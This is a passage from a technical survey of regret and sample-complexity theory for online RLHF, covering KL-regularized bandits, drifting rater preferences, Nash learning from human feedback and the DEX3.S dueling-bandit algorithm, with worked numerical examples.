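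where the variance is over responses from a policy π_f that is optimal for some reward f between R̂ and R*. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a slightly looser version, with (1/τ) times the average squared error.

Suppose two responses are equally good, π₀ gives them equal probability, and τ = 0.1. If the learner overestimates the reward difference by 0.1, it loses 0.011. It loses 0.0030 with an error of 0.05 and 0.0008 with an error of 0.025, so halving the error divides the loss by about four. A learner without the penalty always gives the response with the higher estimate, so with an error of 0.1 it may pick a response that is nearly 0.1 worse. Halving the error only halves this loss.

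After t labels, the estimation error is typically of order 1/√t, so its square is of order 1/t. The sum of 1/t from 1 to T is about log T + 0.58, which is 14.4 for a million rounds, while the sum of 1/√t is about 2,000. The factor 1/τ multiplies the 14.4. Reaching an average shortfall of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/(τε) labels, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/ε².

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. For ε below 1/256 and τ below 1/4, some problems require on the order of log N · min(1/(τε), 1/ε²) comparisons. The saving is therefore a factor of τ/ε. At τ = 0.1, a developer who wants an accuracy of 0.003 may save a factor of about 33, but one who needs only 0.1 saves nothing.

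### What the logarithmic theorems assume

The variance in the quadratic formula is over responses from π_f, and the learner never samples from that policy. It has to infer its error on those responses from data it collected under other policies. The theorems differ mainly in how they justify this inference.

Zhao and colleagues (2024) collect comparisons in two stages. The learner first samples from π₀ and fits a reward, then samples from the policy that is optimal for that reward and refits to both sets of labels. The first stage is large enough to bring both fits within τ of R*, so π_f gives any response at most e⁴ (about 55) times the probability that the second-stage policy gives it. The analysis assumes coverage, meaning that for any two candidate rewards, the squared disagreement on any response, apart from a shift common to the whole prompt, is at most D² times its average under π₀.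 If π₀ almost never produces some kind of answer, D² can be enormous. The theorem also has a factor of e^B, which is of the same order as 1/κ, where B is the largest possible reward.

KL-UCB needs no coverage because it uses optimistic reward estimates. Zhao and colleagues show that when R̂ + b is at least R* everywhere, the average squared error is largest under the policy the learner plays, so they can substitute that policy for π_f. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a class with finite eluder dimension d, which measures roughly how often new data can contradict predictions that fit the earlier data. They set c = 16 log(NT/δ), which would square the logarithm in the regret. The stated bound follows if c² = 16 log(NT/δ) instead.

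However, KL-UCB observes noisy numerical rewards, not comparisons. Zhao and colleagues expect the result to extend readily to preference labels but do not carry this out. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a logarithmic bound for comparisons, under both the Bradley-Terry model and the general preference model. Its algorithm uses no exploration bonus. In every round, it samples one response from the policy that is optimal for the current estimate and the other from π₀. This suffices because, with rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate optimal policy gives each response between exp(−1/τ) and exp(1/τ) times its probability under π₀, so data from one policy carry some information about every other.

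That information can be very limited. The theorem statements abbreviate the dependence on KL strength to exp(1/τ), but the proofs give 4·exp(2/τ + 1)/τ for the Bradley-Terry model and about 16·exp(9/τ)/τ³ for general preferences. These factors are 80 and about 130,000 at τ = 1, and 5 × 10¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁴³ at τ = 0.1. Regret under the Bradley-Terry model is at most 2 per round, so at τ = 0.1 the model's regret bound is trivial for at least the first 26 billion comparisons.

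The experiments in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* do not reach this range. They simulate six actions with five features each. At τ = 1, greedy sampling has only slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods, and it also converges at τ = 1/2 and τ = 1/3. But at τ = 1 the optimal policy gives every action between 0.37 and 2.7 times its reference probability, so the learner explores nearly all of them even without deliberate exploration. The paper leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

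Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the exponential factor by assuming more about the data. In their model, the first response wins with probability μ(φ₁ᵀΘφ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are the feature vectors of the two responses, μ is a known function such as the logistic, and Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix (Θᵀ = −Θ). This model can represent cyclic preferences. The learner has an exploration policy whose responses cover all d feature directions, and C_min, which is at most 1/d, measures how well they cover the least-covered direction. One response in each pair comes from the greedy policy and the other from the exploration policy.

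Lee and colleagues also show that the quadratic loss follows from any strongly convex penalty (one that curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate), not only KL. Let X be the shortfall of a policy against its strongest opponent, and let e be the estimation error. The shortfall is at most of order e times the distance between the two policies, plus e². Strong convexity limits that distance to order √(X/τ), so X ≤ e·√(X/τ) + e², up to constants. Solving for X gives a bound of order e²/τ when τ is small.

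In the table, d is the complexity of the class in the first four rows and the number of features in the last. The table omits constants and shortens "NT/δ" to "NT".

| Result | Feedback | Main extra assumption | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Bradley-Terry comparisons, rewards from 0 to B | π₀ covers all responses (D²) | e^B · (D²/τ² + 1/(τε)) · log N labels |
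| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Noisy rewards, 0 to 1 | None beyond finite d | (d/τ) · log(NT) regret |
| *Greedy Sampling*, Bradley-Terry | Comparisons, rewards from 0 to 1 | None beyond finite d | (d/τ) · exp(2/τ) · log(NT) regret |
| *Greedy Sampling*, general preferences | Comparisons | None beyond finite d | (d/τ³) · exp(9/τ) · log(NT) regret |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | Comparisons, bilinear model | Exploration policy (C_min) | d⁴ (log T)²/(τκC_min) regret |

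Lee and colleagues prove a second bound for the same algorithm, of order d²√T · log T/√(κC_min), and the smaller of the two applies. With d = 10, C_min = 0.1, κ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, again ignoring constants, the √T bound falls below one unit of regret per round after about 135 million comparisons, and the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one only after about 23 billion. At realistic label counts, these theorems therefore give evidence about how fast regret grows, but they can't be used to estimate how many raters to hire.

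### Where the proofs need one reward function

The quadratic formula and the identity at the start of Xiong and colleagues' proof both remain exact under drift if the current reward R_t replaces R*. Lee and colleagues' inequality likewise holds for any estimate and any true matrix. The proofs use the assumption of a fixed preference oracle in a later step, to show that an estimate fitted to all past data is close to the truth.

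*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* makes this claim by showing that no wrong candidate P can fit the labels much better than the true P*. For each label y, the proof takes the square root of P(y)/P*(y) and averages it over the possible outcomes. If the label really comes from P*, the average is at most 1, so the product over many labels stays bounded. Suppose raters are evenly split now but chose the first response 60% of the time when they gave the old labels. For the candidate that predicts 60%, the average is 1.015 per old label, so the product grows to about 3 million over 1,000 old labels. This outdated candidate fits the old labels better than the current P* does, and the proof no longer rules it out.

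The KL-UCB guarantee depends on R̂ + b being at least R* for every response in every round. This condition fails if the reward of a neglected response rises above its old estimate plus its remaining bonus, and the proof can then no longer substitute the learner's own policy for π_f.

The two-stage method needs both of its fits to lie within τ of the same R*. If the reward moved by up to ν between the stages, the limit on the probability ratio would grow from e⁴ to exp(4 + 2ν/τ), even if the final fit were accurate for the new reward. With ν = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the limit rises from 55 to about 22,000. The final fit would not be accurate, however, because it pools labels from both stages and so has the bias already described for iterative DPO.

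All these theorems compare the learner with the optimal policy for one unchanging reward or preference function, so none of them bounds dynamic regret.

### The learner stops looking again

For a linear reward, neither the matrix Σ nor the exploration bonus depends on the labels, so a run of surprising labels cannot raise the bonus. If preferences change, the bonus keeps shrinking as though every old trial still reflected the current raters' preferences.

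Suppose response A has a reward of 0.8 and response B a reward of 0.3. With N = 100, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, c² = 16 log(NT/δ) is about 343. A learner without a KL penalty, which always picks the response with the highest R̂ + b, tries B about 1,370 times. By then the bonus on B has fallen to 0.5, the difference between the two rewards, and the learner never tries B again. If B later becomes the better response, the learner collects no data that could reveal the change.

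The KL penalty prevents this complete stop. If π₀ gives A and B equal probability and τ = 0.1, the learner still gives B about once in 150 rounds after the bonus has vanished. At τ = 0.05, it gives B about once in 22,000 rounds. A developer who weakens the penalty to get higher reward also makes the learner much slower to detect change.

Even a learner that tries B once in 150 rounds recovers slowly when B improves. At τ = 0.1 with no bonus left, such a learner has tried B 700 times after about 105,000 rounds. If the reward of B then jumps to 1, B's pooled average needs another 1,750 trials to overtake A's. The learner tries B more often as its estimate rises, but still takes about 24,000 rounds to favor B and accumulates a regret of about 4,300 before it does. As with iterative DPO, the delay and the regret both grow in proportion to the length of the history.

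Greedy sampling still explores in this example because the second response always comes from π₀. The learner would compare A with B in about half of all rounds, however sure it was of A, so it would keep getting new evidence, and only the weight of the old labels would delay the change. The exploration policy of Lee and colleagues has the same effect. The benefit is smaller with language models, since π₀ spreads its probability over a vast number of responses and rarely produces the same one twice.

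Lee and colleagues also analyse an algorithm for problems with many features. It is the most exposed to drift because it uses no labels after a fixed number of exploration rounds. It then computes a policy and plays it until the end. Its regret is of order √T under a fixed oracle. If a lasting change in preferences makes the chosen policy worse than the new optimum by a fixed amount, every remaining round adds that amount to the regret.

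### What slow drift costs

A sudden reversal is the worst case, which leaves open whether logarithmic regret holds under a gentle drift. The following calculation covers one simple problem and is not a theorem. In each of T = 1,000,000 rounds, the learner observes a single number plus noise of variance 1. It estimates the number by averaging all observations so far, and its regret in that round is the squared error, with the constant factor, which depends on τ, set to 1.

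If the number never changes, the expected loss in round t is 1/t and the total is about 14. Now let the number rise steadily by V = 0.1 in total. At round t it has risen by Vt/T, while the average of the past has risen by only half as much. The bias is Vt/(2T), and its square adds

Σ V²t²/(4T²) ≈ V²T/12 ≈ 830.

Total regret is then about 850 instead of 14. The bias exceeds the noise after roughly 74,000 rounds, less than a tenth of the way through the collection. By the last round, the squared bias is 2,500 times the variance of the estimate. For fixed V, regret now grows in proportion to T rather than logarithmically. An estimator that gives old labels less weight would reduce the bias but increase the noise.

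The quadratic loss reduces the effect of drift on regret. If the learner incurred the absolute error instead, as in the usual analysis without a KL penalty, the same bias would add VT/4, or 25,000, to a total of about 2,000. Yet the two guarantees begin to fail at almost the same level of drift, with regret doubling once V reaches about 0.013 for squared errors and about 0.008 for absolute errors. For drift to stay below these levels, a pair on which raters were evenly split would have to remain within about one percentage point of 50% over a million labels.

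## Nash learning from human feedback

The guarantees so far mostly assume that one reward function explains every label. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes dropping the reward function. The developer instead fits a preference model, which predicts how often raters prefer one response to another, and then looks for a Nash policy, which no other policy beats on average under those preferences. Lee and colleagues adopt the same target because a Nash policy exists even when preferences are cyclic and there may be no Condorcet winner.

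Let P(a, b) be the probability that response a beats response b, with the prompt omitted from the notation. P(a, π) is the probability that a beats a response drawn from policy π, and P(π, π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′.

### Why some theorists give up the reward

Suppose response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.8, 2 beats 3 with probability 0.6, and 3 beats 1 with probability 0.6. The margins over one half are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Any policy that always gives the same response loses to one of the others, so a Nash policy has to mix them in proportions that give every opponent even odds. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. The Nash policy is therefore (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), with response 3 getting the largest share because the margin between responses 1 and 2 is the largest.

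A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to this cycle depends on which responses the developer samples. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward reproduces each response's average win rate against the sampled responses. If the developer samples all three equally often, response 1 wins 57% on average and response 2 wins 43%, so the fitted reward ranks them 1, 3, 2. If 80% of the samples are response 3 and the rest are split evenly between the other two, response 1 wins 45% and response 2 wins 55%, so the ranking reverses to 2, 3, 1 even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. In iterative training, where each round samples from a new model, a developer could easily mistake such a reversal for preference drift.

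A preference model avoids this problem, at least with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, because it estimates each P(a, b) separately. Munos and colleagues also show that reward and win rate can favor different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and preferences have no cycles. In their example, which restricts the allowed policies, one policy has the highest average reward, but another narrowly beats it, winning 50.5% of comparisons.

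As in reward-based RLHF, the objective usually includes a KL penalty, which now applies to both players:

J(π, π′) = P(π, π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash policy π*. It satisfies

π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(P(a, π*)/τ),

which is the closed form from reward-based RLHF with the win rate against π* in place of the reward. The shortfall of any policy π is 1/2 minus its lowest value of J over all opponents.

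At the same τ, the KL penalty keeps a policy based on win rates closer to π₀ than one based on rewards, because win rates differ by less than the rewards behind them. If A beats B 62% of the time and π₀ gives them equal probability, the regularised Nash policy at τ = 0.1 gives A 77% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the reward-based policy. If raters then switch to preferring B by the same amount, the Nash policy gives A 23% of the time, a smaller shift than the reward-based policy makes. This difference is only a matter of scale, since at τ = 0.024 the Nash policy also gives A 99.3% of the time under the original preferences.

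### Computing the Nash policy of a known oracle

Some guarantees in this literature concern optimisation alone. They take P as given and bound the number of steps that it takes to compute the Nash policy. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, is based on mirror descent, a method that improves a policy by small multiplicative updates. Each step first pulls the current policy slightly towards the reference policy,

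m_t(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−ητ) · π₀(a)^(ητ),

where η is the step size. It then shifts probability towards responses that do well against this mixture:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ m_t(a) · exp(η · P(a, m_t)).

The convergence proof shows that every step reduces the distance to the Nash policy by a fixed proportion, apart from a small error:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

With the step size η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the distance after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At τ = 0.1, this guarantees a distance of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The bound applies to the last policy, a property called last-iterate convergence. Many older methods only guarantee that the average of all their policies converges, since the individual policies may circle around the equilibrium. To use that average, a developer would have to store every past language model and sample from the mixture.

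Munos and colleagues also tried a neural-network version on summarisation. With the language model PaLM 2 as judge, its best setting beat an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons. They caution that this comparison is not fair because the two methods used different learned models of preference.

The proof of the inequality uses the fact that m_t cannot beat π* in the regularised game. If preferences drift, this still holds for the current oracle's Nash policy. But adding up the steps requires the same π* on both sides of the inequality, so a proof for drifting preferences would need an extra term for how far the Nash policy moves. The shrinking step size also delays recovery. If the oracle switches after T₀ steps, the part of the distance that the switch caused falls roughly as (T₀/T)². Reducing it to 1% takes about ten times as many steps as the algorithm had run before the switch.

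This does little harm in the intended use of Nash-MD. The algorithm runs against a stored preference model that stays the same during the run, and its steps require computation but no labels. If the developer obtains a better model of current preferences, it can reset the step size and run the algorithm again. The assumption about raters enters earlier, when the developer fits the preference model.

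Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, instead treat P as something that the learner can query from raters during the run. EGPO takes a trial step and then repeats the step from the same starting point, using the trial policy as the opponent:

π_{t+½}(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−ητ) · π₀(a)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(a, π_t)),

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−ητ) · π₀(a)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(a, π_{t+½})).

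Looking one step ahead prevents the circling. If the estimates of P(a, π) contain independent noise with mean zero and variance of at most about σ², the theorem gives an expected distance of

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T · KL(π* ‖ π₀) + 4σ² log(3K)/τ,

where K is the number of possible responses and the run starts at the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the first term shrinks exponentially, while the bound for Nash-MD shrinks only as 1/T. However, the theorem limits η to about 1/(2K). At τ = 0.1 and without noise, the bound guarantees a distance of 0.01 after about 1,300 steps when K = 10, but only after 1.2 million when K = 10,000, which is far more than Nash-MD needs. A language model has vastly more possible responses than that.

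Noise greatly increases the number of labels needed for the guarantee. With K = 10, holding the noise term at 0.01 takes about 3,400 labels per response for each estimate. Over 1,300 steps of two estimates each, this requires nearly 90 million labels for a problem with ten responses. Zhou and colleagues used a fixed classifier instead of people as the ground truth in their language-model experiment. EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference policy 77% of the time, compared with 73% for their implementation of Nash-MD.

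EGPO has one advantage when preferences change, because it uses fresh labels in every step and never pools them with old ones. Its theorem holds for any starting policy, so if the oracle changes once, one can apply the theorem again, with the policy at the time of the change as the new start and the Nash policy of the new oracle as the target. Recovery does not slow down as the run gets longer, since the step size is constant. If the oracle keeps changing, however, the theorem no longer applies, because no single π* is the target for the whole run.

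### Learning an unknown oracle from labels

A developer rarely knows P and must estimate it from a limited number of labels. Ye and colleagues describe their work as the statistical complement to that of Munos and colleagues, who study a "fixed and known preference oracle". In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) also observe that most analyses assume a fixed, known game. Ye, Nan and their colleagues all treat the oracle as unknown but still assume that it is fixed.

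Ye and colleagues argue that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to suffice, because it would have to cover the responses of policies far from the one that generated it. To show how far apart language models can be, they measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two sizes of the Gemma model. They therefore use the online loop that Xiong and colleagues used for rewards, with a main agent and an enhancer. In each round, the learner refits a preference function P̂ to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood. The main agent plays the Nash policy of P̂, and the enhancer plays the policy that makes the outcome of the comparison most uncertain.

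Ye and colleagues bound the number of rounds using the eluder coefficient, which is built from a ratio. The numerator is how much a candidate preference function can disagree with P̂ about a new pair of policies, and the denominator is how much the two disagree about the comparisons already made. When the ratio is large, the existing data do little to constrain predictions about the new pair. The eluder coefficient d(T) is the largest possible sum of the squared ratios over T rounds, with each square capped at 1. It measures how often a learner that has fitted all the old comparisons can still predict new ones badly.

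Theorem 2 sets the number of rounds T to the smallest n with n ≥ 2d(n). The average squared ratio is then at most one half, so there is at least one round in which the old data already settle most of what matters. The batch size is

m = 18T · log(2TN/δ)/ε²,

where N is the number of candidate preference functions and δ the allowed probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the T main agents then has a shortfall of at most ε. As an example, take an eluder coefficient of 10, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The theorem requires 20 rounds of 738,000 labels, or nearly 15 million in total. Doubling the eluder coefficient roughly quadruples the total.

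The fixed preference oracle enters when the learner refits P̂ to all past data. In the offline case, Ye and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

Σᵢ (P̂(aᵢ, bᵢ) − P*(aᵢ, bᵢ))² ≤ log(N/δ),

where the sum runs over all comparisons, and their sketch of the online proof relies on a similar bound. The right-hand side does not grow with the number of labels, so the average error must shrink. In the example, it is 16.8. Now suppose half of the labels date from a time when every probability was 0.1 higher or lower than today. A flexible pooled estimate is then off by about 0.05 on each comparison, and the sum exceeds 16.8 after about 6,700 labels, less than 1% of one batch.

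The bound on the number of surprising rounds still holds under drift, at least for a linear Bradley-Terry model, as in the theorem of Xiong and colleagues. In that model, the ratio is at most a constant times their feature uncertainty.

Ye and colleagues retrained a preference model on all past labels in each of three rounds. The resulting policy won 78% of comparisons against one trained offline. A separate, frozen preference model supplied the labels, so the preferences behind them could not drift.

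### Exploration without a fitted preference model

Nan and colleagues study methods that need less computation because they update the policy directly, without fitting a preference model. They prove that one of these, INPO, can fail on a constructed problem unless the number of samples grows exponentially in 1/τ. At τ = 0.1, this lower bound rules out almost nothing, but at τ = 0.0025, the default in their experiments, it exceeds 10⁴¹ samples. Yet INPO with this default raised a Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35% to 54% in three rounds, so the constructed problem is evidently much harder than ordinary fine-tuning.

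The paper's own algorithm, ENPO, adds exploration. In every round, it chooses an opponent policy that exposes poorly tested parts of the preference game and keeps the new policy close to the previous one. Its regret over T rounds is bounded by order √T, up to logarithmic factors, without the exponential dependence on 1/τ. However, the number of labels grows much faster than the number of rounds. In round t, ENPO obtains t fresh labels for each response it has collected for comparison, against opponents from the current policy, for a total of about T⁴/4 labels after T rounds. Halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds and therefore about 256 times as many labels.

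Collecting new labels each round is expensive, but it helps when preferences drift. The learner reuses old responses but not old labels, so every estimated win rate reflects the current raters and avoids the bias of the pooled estimate. The theorem still assumes a single P* and guarantees nothing if preferences change, because a fast enough drift could move the Nash policy away before the updates reach it.

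A variant, BENPO, has regret of order (d/τ) · log(TN/δ), where d is the eluder coefficient. This bound removes the exponential factor that greedy sampling has for general preferences, but it assumes the learner can solve the game exactly for any given preference function. The theorem again assumes a single P* in a fixed class.

These language-model results are all fairly weak tests of the case for general preferences. In their experiments, Nan and colleagues used training feedback from a reward model, which ranks responses in a single order.

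### From no regret to equilibrium

Another route to a Nash policy is self-play between no-regret learners. A learner has no regret if its average shortfall against every fixed response tends to zero. When it plays against a copy of itself, its own average win rate is 1/2, so for every response c

(1/T) · Σ P_t(c, π_t) ≤ 1/2 + R/T,

where R is the regret bound and R/T tends to zero.

No-regret proofs have to work for changing payoffs even when the oracle is fixed, because the opponent's policy changes in every round. Many therefore allow any sequence of payoffs, including payoffs that change because raters do. This is how Saha and Gupta bound static regret for any sequence of preference matrices.

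The next step, however, does use a fixed preference oracle. If P_t = P throughout, the left-hand side is P(c, π̄), where π̄ is the average of all the policies. No response then beats π̄ by more than R/T, so π̄ is nearly a Nash policy. If P_t changes and P̄ is its average over time, the left-hand side becomes

P̄(c, π̄) + (1/T) · Σ [P_t − P̄](c, π_t − π̄).

The second term measures whether the policy changes with the preferences. If the two are unrelated, as when two teams of raters alternate at random, the term is close to zero and π̄ approximates the Nash policy of the time-averaged preferences P̄. If they are related, π̄ can differ from that Nash policy. Suppose A beats B by a margin of 0.3 in the first half, and B beats A by 0.1 in the second. A learner that gives A in the first half and B in the second has no regret, but its average policy is an even mix, while the Nash policy of P̄ always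 gives A.

Saha and Gupta's bound holds in general against any fixed mixture of responses, including the Nash policy of the averaged matrix P̄. The learner therefore does nearly as well as that policy over the whole period, but need not converge to it. A developer who fits a flexible preference model to pooled labels and solves the resulting game does reach the Nash policy of P̄, provided the labels for each pair are spread evenly over time.

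### A cycle that changes

The three-response cycle shows how badly the Nash policy of averaged preferences can perform for the current raters. Suppose that halfway through collection, the margin of response 1 over 2 falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the margin of 3 over 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.3, while the margin of 2 over 3 stays at 0.1. The table gives the unregularised Nash policy for each set of preferences and its win rate against the strongest opponent in each half.

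| Preferences | 1 over 2 | 2 over 3 | 3 over 1 | Nash policy | Win rate, first half | Win rate, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 50% | 46% |
| Late | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 34% | 50% |
| Averaged | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 42% | 48% |

After the change, the old Nash policy wins only 46% against its best opponent, which is either response 2 or response 3. The policy for the averaged preferences P̄ cannot be beaten under P̄, but in each half, raters prefer some other response to it.

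Still, a loss of 4 percentage points is modest when two of the three probabilities have moved by 20. In general, the old Nash policy's worst win rate falls by at most the largest change in any pair, with or without the KL penalty. It falls by much less here because the policy mixes responses, so gains on some partly offset losses on others. Without a cycle, the win rate can fall further. If A's probability of beating B drops by the same 20 points, from 60% to 40%, the old policy still always gives A and wins only 40% of the time against B.

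Mixing also helps less if the cycle disappears. Suppose the only change to the early preferences is that response 1 now beats response 3 by 0.3. Response 1 is then the Condorcet winner, and the old policy wins 26% of the time against it.

A pooled preference model adapts gradually in this example. If a fraction w of the labels for each pair is new, the model's Nash policy is (0.2, 0.2 + 0.4w, 0.6 − 0.4w), and that policy's deficit against the best opponent is 0.04(1 − w). By contrast, iterative DPO with a pooled reward kept favoring the wrong response until the new labels outweighed the old. Adding more labels in the same proportions doesn't help in either case.

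### Disagreement and change over time

Advocates of general preference models stress the diversity of human preferences, which might suggest that these models already allow for changing raters. Munos and colleagues offer some support for this with an example of three groups of raters, each with one strong opinion, whose combined preferences form a cycle. When the groups are nearly equal in size, a tiny change in their proportions makes a reward-maximising policy switch from always giving one response to always giving another, while the Nash policy changes smoothly.

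The comparison is less favourable to the Nash policy once the reward-based policy has a KL penalty. Suppose the first group makes up 30.3% of raters and the other two 34.8% each. At τ = 0.1, with a uniform reference policy and all pairs sampled equally, the reward-based policy gives the top response 44% of the time and the bottom one 24%. If the first group instead makes up 36.3%, these two responses swap shares, which is a noticeable change but not a jump from 0 to 100%. The Nash policy's smoothness also depends on the cycle. With only two responses and no penalty, the Nash policy also jumps when the majority changes.

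A more basic problem is that P(a, b), the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a to b, takes the population of raters as given. It can represent any mix of opinions, but only at one time. Munos and colleagues show that an ideal preference model does not depend on which responses the developer samples. They infer that the developer can keep the model from round to round and add new data, but must relearn a reward model from scratch. If the population changes, keeping the preference model becomes a disadvantage, because it retains the opinions of earlier raters.

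When rater preferences drift, even an ideal preference model again depends on the sampling. For each pair, it learns an average over the dates on which raters compared that pair, and these dates may differ between pairs. Suppose early raters rank three responses A, B, C and later raters rank them C, A, B, with the better response always winning 60% of the time. Raters compare A with B in both periods, but B with C only early and A with C only late, which can easily happen when each round samples from a new model. In the pooled data, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the fitted model contains a cycle even though raters had a consistent ranking in each period. Its Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. Under the later raters' preferences, this policy wins only 43% of the time against C, while always giving C would beat both other responses.

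General preference models can limit the damage by estimating every pair separately. A change in one pair then does not distort the others, whereas with a linear reward it made raters appear to dislike friendliness. But the number of probabilities to estimate then grows with the square of the number of responses. To keep the label count manageable, the theorem of Ye and colleagues requires a small eluder coefficient, which means that comparisons of some pairs must be informative about others. Outdated labels can then mislead the learner about pairs whose probabilities never changed.

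## DEX3.S, a dueling-bandit algorithm for changing preferences

The RLHF theorems bound regret only for a fixed preference oracle. Saha and Gupta (2021, revised for publication in 2022) proved the first bounds on dynamic regret for dueling bandits. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, 2022) credit them with introducing the version of the problem in which preferences change.

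In the DEX3.S setting, an adversary may choose the preference matrix P_t for each round, and the matrices need not come from rewards. The learner compares two of K arms per round. Its regret for the round is again the average margin by which the benchmark arm beats the two chosen arms, which is at most 0.5.

### Two learners playing each other

The algorithm builds on EXP3, a method for ordinary bandits, in which the learner picks one arm and sees a numerical reward. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) proved regret bounds for EXP3 and several variants. These bounds hold for any sequence of rewards, even one that an adversary chooses.

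A comparison yields a winner instead of a reward. One remedy is to run two copies of EXP3, a method Busa-Fekete and colleagues call "sparring". One copy picks the left arm and the other picks the right arm, and each receives a reward of 1 if its arm wins and 0 if it loses. If the right copy picks b_t in round t, arm k would earn the left copy an expected reward of P_t(k, b_t). As in self-play for Nash policies, the guarantee covers any change in this reward, whether the opponent or the raters cause it.

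The regrets of the two players add up to the regret of the duel. Against a benchmark arm c, the left player falls short by P_t(c, b_t) − P_t(a_t, b_t) and the right player by P_t(c, a_t) − P_t(b_t, a_t). Since P_t(a_t, b_t) and P_t(b_t, a_t) sum to 1, the two shortfalls sum to

P_t(c, a_t) + P_t(c, b_t) − 1,

which is exactly twice the dueling regret. A bound for each player therefore gives a bound for the pair, and no step relates P_t to the matrix of any other round. The learner never fits a pooled estimate, so it avoids the step where the RLHF proofs need a fixed oracle.

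### One update by hand

Each player keeps a weight W(k) for every arm and draws an arm with probability

p(k) = (1 − γ) · W(k)/ΣW + γ/K,

where ΣW is the sum of all the weights. With probability γ, the player ignores the weights and picks at random. After the label arrives, the player estimates what each arm would have earned:

ĝ(k) = (y·1[k drawn] + β)/p(k).

Here y is 1 if the player's arm won, and 1[k drawn] is 1 for the drawn arm and 0 for the rest. Dividing by p(k) is called importance weighting. A player that draws an arm 1% of the time sees only 1% of the wins the arm would have had, so it counts each one 100 times, and the estimate is correct on average. The small constant β adds a bonus that is largest for rarely drawn arms. Saha and Gupta use this bonus to show that, with high probability, the estimates never fall far below the arms' true totals.

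DEX3.P, the version for static regret, multiplies each weight by exp(ηĝ(k)), where η is the learning rate. DEX3.S, the version for dynamic regret, also shares out a little weight in every round, as Auer and colleagues did in EXP3.S:

W_new(k) = W(k) · exp(ηĝ(k)) + (eα/K) · ΣW, with α = 1/T and e ≈ 2.718.

For K = 10 arms, T = 1,000,000 rounds and S = 10, the theorem sets η = β = √(S/(KT)) = 0.001 and γ = 2ηK = 0.02. Suppose the left player's weights are 0.91 for arm A and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The left player draws B, one of those nine, the right player draws A, and the rater prefers B.

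| Left player's arm | Weight before | Probability before | Estimate ĝ | Weight after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.910000 | 89.38% | 0.001 | 0.910001 | 89.30% |
| B | 0.010000 | 1.18% | 84.8 | 0.010886 | 1.27% |
| Each of the other eight | 0.010000 | 1.18% | 0.085 | 0.010001 | 1.18% |

One unexpected win raises B's weight by about 9%. If B had lost, its estimate would have been just the bonus of 0.085, and the weights would hardly have changed. The player lowers an arm's relative weight only by raising the other arms' weights more often.

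The shared term adds 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ of the total weight to each arm, which is too small to see in the table but matters over a long run. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time for 500,000 rounds, and the preference then reverses. In plain EXP3, without the bonus or the sharing, the logarithm of A's lead over B grows by about 0.2η per round and then shrinks at the same rate, so B needs another 500,000 rounds to catch up. A pooled estimate has the same delay. With sharing, B's weight can't fall below about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ of the total, so at η = 0.001 B needs at most about 76,000 rounds to catch up, however long A has led. The bonus shortens the delay further, because it gives an arm that the player almost never draws up to half a win per round.

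### What the bounds guarantee

The table gives Saha and Gupta's bounds for K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, without constants and logarithms. In their proof, S counts the blocks of time between changes, so S = 10 means nine changes. A total variation of V = 10 is a lot of movement, for instance 25 swings of one pair's preference probability between 30% and 70%.

| Benchmark | What the learner must know | Order of the bound | Total regret | Average per comparison |
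|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed arm, any preferences | Nothing about the changes | √(KT) | 3,200 | 0.003 |
| Best arm of each block, S = 10 | S | √(SKT) | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| Best arm of each block, S = 10 | Nothing about the changes | S√(KT) | 32,000 | 0.032 |
| Best arm of each round, V = 10 | V | V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 46,000 | 0.046 |

An average regret of 0.01 means that the current best arm would beat the arms shown 51% of the time, which would be excellent. But the constants and logarithms in the bound are large. With S = 10 and a failure probability of 5%, the terms in the proof add up to more than 200,000, or over 0.2 per comparison. This bound is better than the worst possible regret of 0.5, but it does not guarantee good answers.

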